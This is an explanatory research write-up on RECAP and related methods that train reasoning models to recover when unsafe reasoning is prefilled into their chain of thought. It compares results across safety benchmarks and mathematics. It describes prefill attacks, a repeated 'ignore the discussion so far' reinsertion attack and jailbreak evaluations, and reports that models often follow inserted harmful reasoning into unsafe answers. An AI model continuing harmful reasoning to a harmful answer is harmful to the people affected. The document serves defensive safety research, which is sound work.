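|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing inserted | 14.0 | 35.9 | 57.8 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 95.2 |
| From the 1.5B model | 13.3 | 20.8 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 35.1 | 76.7 |
| From the 32B model | 51.1 | 63.6 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 74.4 | 84.4 |

The 1.5B and 32B models scored about the same when they were given their own reasoning back, so the content of the inserted reasoning matters much more than the act of inserting it. The 32B model was the safest of the distilled models, but its score fell the most when it was given the weakest model's reasoning, ending up below the 8B and 14B models. Qwen3-4B became less safe even when given reasoning from the 32B model, which was less safe than Qwen3-4B to begin with.

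The same thing happens in mathematics. On a set of 500 problems, the 32B model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it continued the 1.5B model's reasoning. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.2% when it continued the 32B model's reasoning, although a good start also contains part of the solution. Gaps in refusal training cannot explain these changes. They look more like the general tendency to extend a text that Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency.

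### How RECAP works

RECAP turns this weakness into training data:

1. Before training, the distilled 7B model, which has weak safety training, reasons about each harmful prompt five times. A classifier picks out an unsafe attempt, and the developer keeps its first 500 words.
2. For harmless prompts, a copy of the same model that has become overcautious through fine-tuning writes reasoning that leans towards refusal.
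3. The developer inserts this flawed reasoning at the start of the response for half of the harmful and harmless prompts. The other half start normally.
4. The policy continues each response 16 times, finishing the reasoning and writing an answer.
5. A reward model scores the final answer only, for safety on harmful prompts and for helpfulness on harmless ones.
6. The update changes the probabilities of the tokens after the inserted text and ignores the inserted tokens themselves.

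Leaving aside the limits on how far one update can go, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,p)\sim Q,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,p)}\left[A(x,p,y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, p, y_{<t})\right],$$

where $p$ is the inserted reasoning, which may be empty, and $y$ is the policy's continuation. The only change from the ordinary policy gradient is the starting state. Because $p$ comes from a fixed distribution $Q$, it makes no difference how rarely the policy would write it. Leaving the tokens of $p$ out of the sum ensures that a successful recovery does not make the harmful reasoning before it more likely. That effect would be small anyway, since all 16 continuations share the same $p$ and their advantages add up to zero.

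The objective has no KL penalty, but it still favours recovery, because a policy that always refuses when it writes the response from the start still loses reward whenever it follows inserted reasoning to a harmful answer.

Peng and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems with no inserted reasoning. About 500 of the harmful prompts began with unsafe reasoning, which gave 8,000 continuations from harmful states. The earlier worked example had two or three compliant openings.

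### Comparison with SFT and plain RL

The RL baseline uses the same prompts and algorithm, DAPO, without the insertions. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards a prompt if its rollouts all fail or all succeed. The table gives scores in percent for the distilled Llama-8B, averaged over three runs. Fortress is a set of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about risks to national security and public safety, and it has a harmless counterpart.

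| Test | Original | SFT | Plain RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe | 57.8 | 73.5 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| StrongREJECT with flawed reasoning inserted, safe | 45.1 | 57.5 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| WildJailbreak, safe | 24.4 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Fortress, safe | 60.8 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 86.8 |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 90.4 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Fortress, harmless requests answered | 90.0 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 91.8 |

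Plain RL recovered from inserted harmful reasoning much better than SFT, as exposure bias predicts. It also had a fair chance to learn recovery, because a model that fails on 42% of plain requests will write plenty of reasoning that goes along with harmful requests early in training. But it still failed 21% of the time when the reasoning started badly, and its lead over SFT was about the same with inserted reasoning (22 points) as without it (23 points). On the distilled Qwen-14B, however, inserting reasoning increased the lead from 14 points to 21.

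On jailbreak prompts, plain RL barely beat SFT on WildJailbreak and fell 5 points behind it on Fortress, or 7 points for the 14B model. RL's large lead on reworded requests in the experiment by Kim and colleagues may therefore come in large part from the disguised requests among its training prompts.

RECAP nearly closed the gap under inserted reasoning and scored 16 to 18 points higher than plain RL on the two jailbreak sets. The jailbreak tests involve no inserted reasoning, so the benefit extends to reasoning that the model writes itself. RECAP also answered more harmless requests than either baseline, so the benefit does not come from a general habit of refusing. Human annotators who read 250 of the responses also found RECAP safer, rating 92.8% of its responses safe compared with 82.0% of plain RL's.

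An independent replication supports the result for inserted reasoning. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, trained the distilled Qwen-14B with RECAP on different data. The model's safety score after inserted reasoning rose from 53.7% to 99.0%, while three supervised methods scored between 47.3% and 63.6%.

### Which starting states help

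In one ablation, an experiment that changes a single part of a method, Peng and colleagues varied only the kind of reasoning they inserted into harmful prompts. The model wrote its own continuations in every case. Scores are again the percentage of safe answers from the distilled Llama-8B:

| Reasoning inserted during training | StrongREJECT | With flawed reasoning inserted | WildJailbreak | Fortress |
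|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 82.4 | 63.4 | 70.9 |
| Unsafe | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.5 | 84.7 |
| Safe | 71.9 | 57.8 | 33.9 | 65.9 |

All three versions trained on-policy, yet their WildJailbreak scores differ by 56 points. On-policy sampling is therefore not enough, and the result also depends heavily on the states the model samples from. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor result for safe insertions to how easy the task is, since the model can earn its reward by continuing the safe text.

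Harmful starting states might also help simply by making the task harder. If every prompt had a 97% chance of a safe answer, 61% of groups of 16 answers would be entirely safe, and DAPO would discard them. At 79%, roughly the score of plain RL after inserted reasoning, it would discard only 2% of groups for this reason. With inserted reasoning, the model therefore keeps producing failures it can learn from after it has mastered the plain prompts.

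Research on mathematics supports this explanation in part. *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts rollouts from a weaker model's wrong solutions and adjusts the length of each prefix so that the policy succeeds about 75% of the time. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on five reasoning tests was 39.6 with ordinary GRPO, 42.2 with wrong prefixes, 40.5 with prefixes of random tokens and 36.6 with correct prefixes. Correct prefixes can help on problems that a model almost never solves, which are the target of *PrefixRL*, a method from *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026). These findings are consistent with each other if a prefix helps when it moves the success rate towards the middle of its range, where rollouts differ most in reward.

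The amount of insertion matters too. In these runs, only the harmful prompts contained inserted reasoning:

| Setting | StrongREJECT, flawed reasoning inserted | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insertions | 87.5 | 69.2 | 71.3 | 90.4 |
| 25% of harmful prompts | 95.2 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 96.0 |
| 75% of harmful prompts | 96.8 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 91.2 |
| 100% of harmful prompts | 97.4 | 80.4 | 82.7 | 89.8 |
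| 100 words inserted | 93.0 | 73.9 | 79.8 | 92.4 |
| 500 words inserted | 98.4 | 83.7 | 83.0 | 91.2 |
| 700 words inserted | 97.1 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.8 |

Inserting harmful reasoning in a quarter of the harmful prompts was enough to teach the model most of what it would learn about handling inserted reasoning, but it made the model no safer on jailbreak prompts. Recovering from inserted reasoning and resisting jailbreaks are evidently separate skills, and resisting jailbreaks takes more training.

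Putting insertions in every harmful prompt, rather than in 75% of them, lowered the WildJailbreak score by about 5 points. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model no longer learns to start safely by itself. That can be true only of disguised requests, because the same model was still safe on 98.7% of plain ones. It also remained well ahead of plain RL on both jailbreak sets. *Reuse your FLOPs* similarly reports that RL on prefixed problems alone improved performance on problems without a prefix, though more slowly when the prefixes were very long. In RECAP, lengthening the insertions from 500 to 700 words lowered the WildJailbreak score and made the model less helpful, but gave the best Fortress score. Differences of 3 or 4 points may be noise.

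### Attacks on the recovery itself

Peng and colleagues designed two attacks against models trained with RECAP. In the first, the attacker writes the entire reasoning and closes it, so the model must answer at once. With RECAP, the Llama model still gave safe answers 98.1% of the time and Qwen-14B 96.5%, against 70.3% and 73.5% with plain RL. In the second, the attacker waits until the model has responded, tells it to ignore the discussion so far and inserts the flawed reasoning again. After three rounds, the score was 97.4% with RECAP and 69.7% with plain RL. Peng and colleagues also report gains against requests hidden in code, rewritten requests and optimised attack strings, none of which appeared in training.

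RECAP is meant to teach a model to correct its reasoning, but in the first attack the model writes no reasoning. It must have learned to refuse at the start of the answer, whatever came before. Zhou and colleagues found more evidence of this in a RECAP-trained 8B model. After inserted reasoning, 99.4% of its answers were safe, but its reasoning counted as safety-aware in 57.8% of cases, hardly more than the original model's 53.4%. To count, a sentence had to recognise the harmful intent and use that as a reason to refuse or change direction. On the 14B model, however, the rate rose from 32.9% to 70.9%.

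The marker between reasoning and answer may therefore account for some of the recovery. It lets the model start afresh where refusal training is strongest, as the reinserted assistant's marker did for Claude Sonnet 4. But part of the recovery happens within the reasoning. Peng and colleagues used a looser measure that counts any revision of an earlier claim as self-reflection. They found it in 83.4% of the 14B model's reasoning after an insertion, compared with 59.7% for plain RL. In more than two thirds of these cases, the first self-reflection came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning.

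Scoring only the answer does not reward the model for correcting itself early rather than late. When Zhou and colleagues also rewarded safe reasoning and early recognition of harm, the 8B model's rate of safety-aware reasoning rose to 75.1%, while its rate of safe answers fell slightly to 97.4%.

All of these tests insert the harmful text into the reasoning, before the marker that begins the final answer, so the model still writes the start of that answer itself. RECAP's results are weaker evidence about attacks that fix the opening of the final answer, because the model then has no such fresh start.

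### Mistakes from other models and from the policy itself

RECAP's inserted reasoning is off-policy, since another model wrote it before training began. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead collects the policy's own mistakes. A monitor checks the reasoning in each rollout token by token. When it finds unsafe reasoning, the system cuts the text at the first unsafe token and stores the fragment as a starting point for later rollouts. The store holds 256 fragments and drops the oldest first, so it keeps up with the changing policy. This method is close to DAgger, but uses a reward in place of the expert's labels.

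Zhang and colleagues compared the method with plain RL and with their own reimplementation of RECAP. Each cell gives the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak, followed by the share after 500 tokens of the model's own unsafe reasoning on such prompts:

| Training | Distilled Qwen-7B | Distilled Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 70.5% / 13.0% | 87.8% / 22.0% | 82.8% / 43.4% |
| RECAP | 74.9% / 19.8% | 93.0% / 45.5% | 80.2% / 40.6% |
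| Self-ReSET | 91.3% / 45.0% | 94.6% / 65.0% | 95.1% / 83.0% |

RECAP gained only about 5 points over plain RL on WildJailbreak for the Llama model, compared with 16 in the original experiment, and it did slightly worse than plain RL on Qwen3-8B. Its scores when the model continued from unsafe reasoning it had written itself are also far below the 98.7% from the original insertion test. Those two tests are not directly comparable, because one uses disguised requests and the other plain ones, but Self-ReSET scored much higher than RECAP on the same test.

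On Qwen-7B, RECAP trailed Self-ReSET by 25 points on the second test, even though RECAP's unsafe reasoning came from the same model before training. Using the model's own mistakes therefore may not fully explain Self-ReSET's advantage. Keeping the mistakes up to date may matter more than which model produced them, and so may cutting the reasoning where it first becomes unsafe instead of after a fixed length.

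The mathematics experiments support the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues found that wrong solutions from an earlier version of the policy gave an average score of 40.7, about the same as random tokens and below the 42.2 from a weaker model's errors. The policy's old mistakes were the hardest to recover from at first, but it soon learned to handle them easily.

### Coverage and practice

In RECAP, the starting states are off-policy and the continuations are on-policy. Its success could come from covering harmful states, from practice at finding a way out of them, or from both. Arranging the Llama-8B scores after inserted reasoning by these two factors makes the gap in the evidence visible:

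| Starting state in training | Fixed, pre-written continuation (SFT) | The model's own continuation (RL) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 57.5% | 79.2% |
| Flawed reasoning inserted in half of the safety prompts | Not tested | 98.7% |

When RL is used in both cases, starting from harmful reasoning adds almost 20 points. Determining how much the RL practice itself contributes would require a comparison with supervised training on the same inserted reasoning, which Peng and colleagues don't include in their main experiments or appendices.

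Their nearest baseline is the backtracking method of Zhang, Chi and colleagues, which uses SFT and DPO to teach a model to discard an unsafe start. It scored below plain RL after inserted reasoning (67.5%) but well above it on Fortress (78.5%). However, the method uses a special reset token and different training examples, so the comparison does not hold the starting states fixed.

Related experiments give conflicting evidence about what the missing result would be. Sel and colleagues found that adding RL to supervised training on recovery examples gave no further protection against inserted harmful passages. In the cheating experiment by He, Jiang and colleagues, however, RL worked better than supervised training on such examples. Refusal is probably closer to the first case, since one stock response suits almost any harmful start.

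The test would be easy to run because the original Llama model already reaches a safe answer 45% of the time after flawed reasoning from the 1.5B model. A developer could have it continue each inserted passage several times, keep the safe continuations and use them as SFT targets. The starting states and the model writing the continuations would then be the same as at the start of RECAP's training, so the main remaining differences would be the reward and the fresh sampling.
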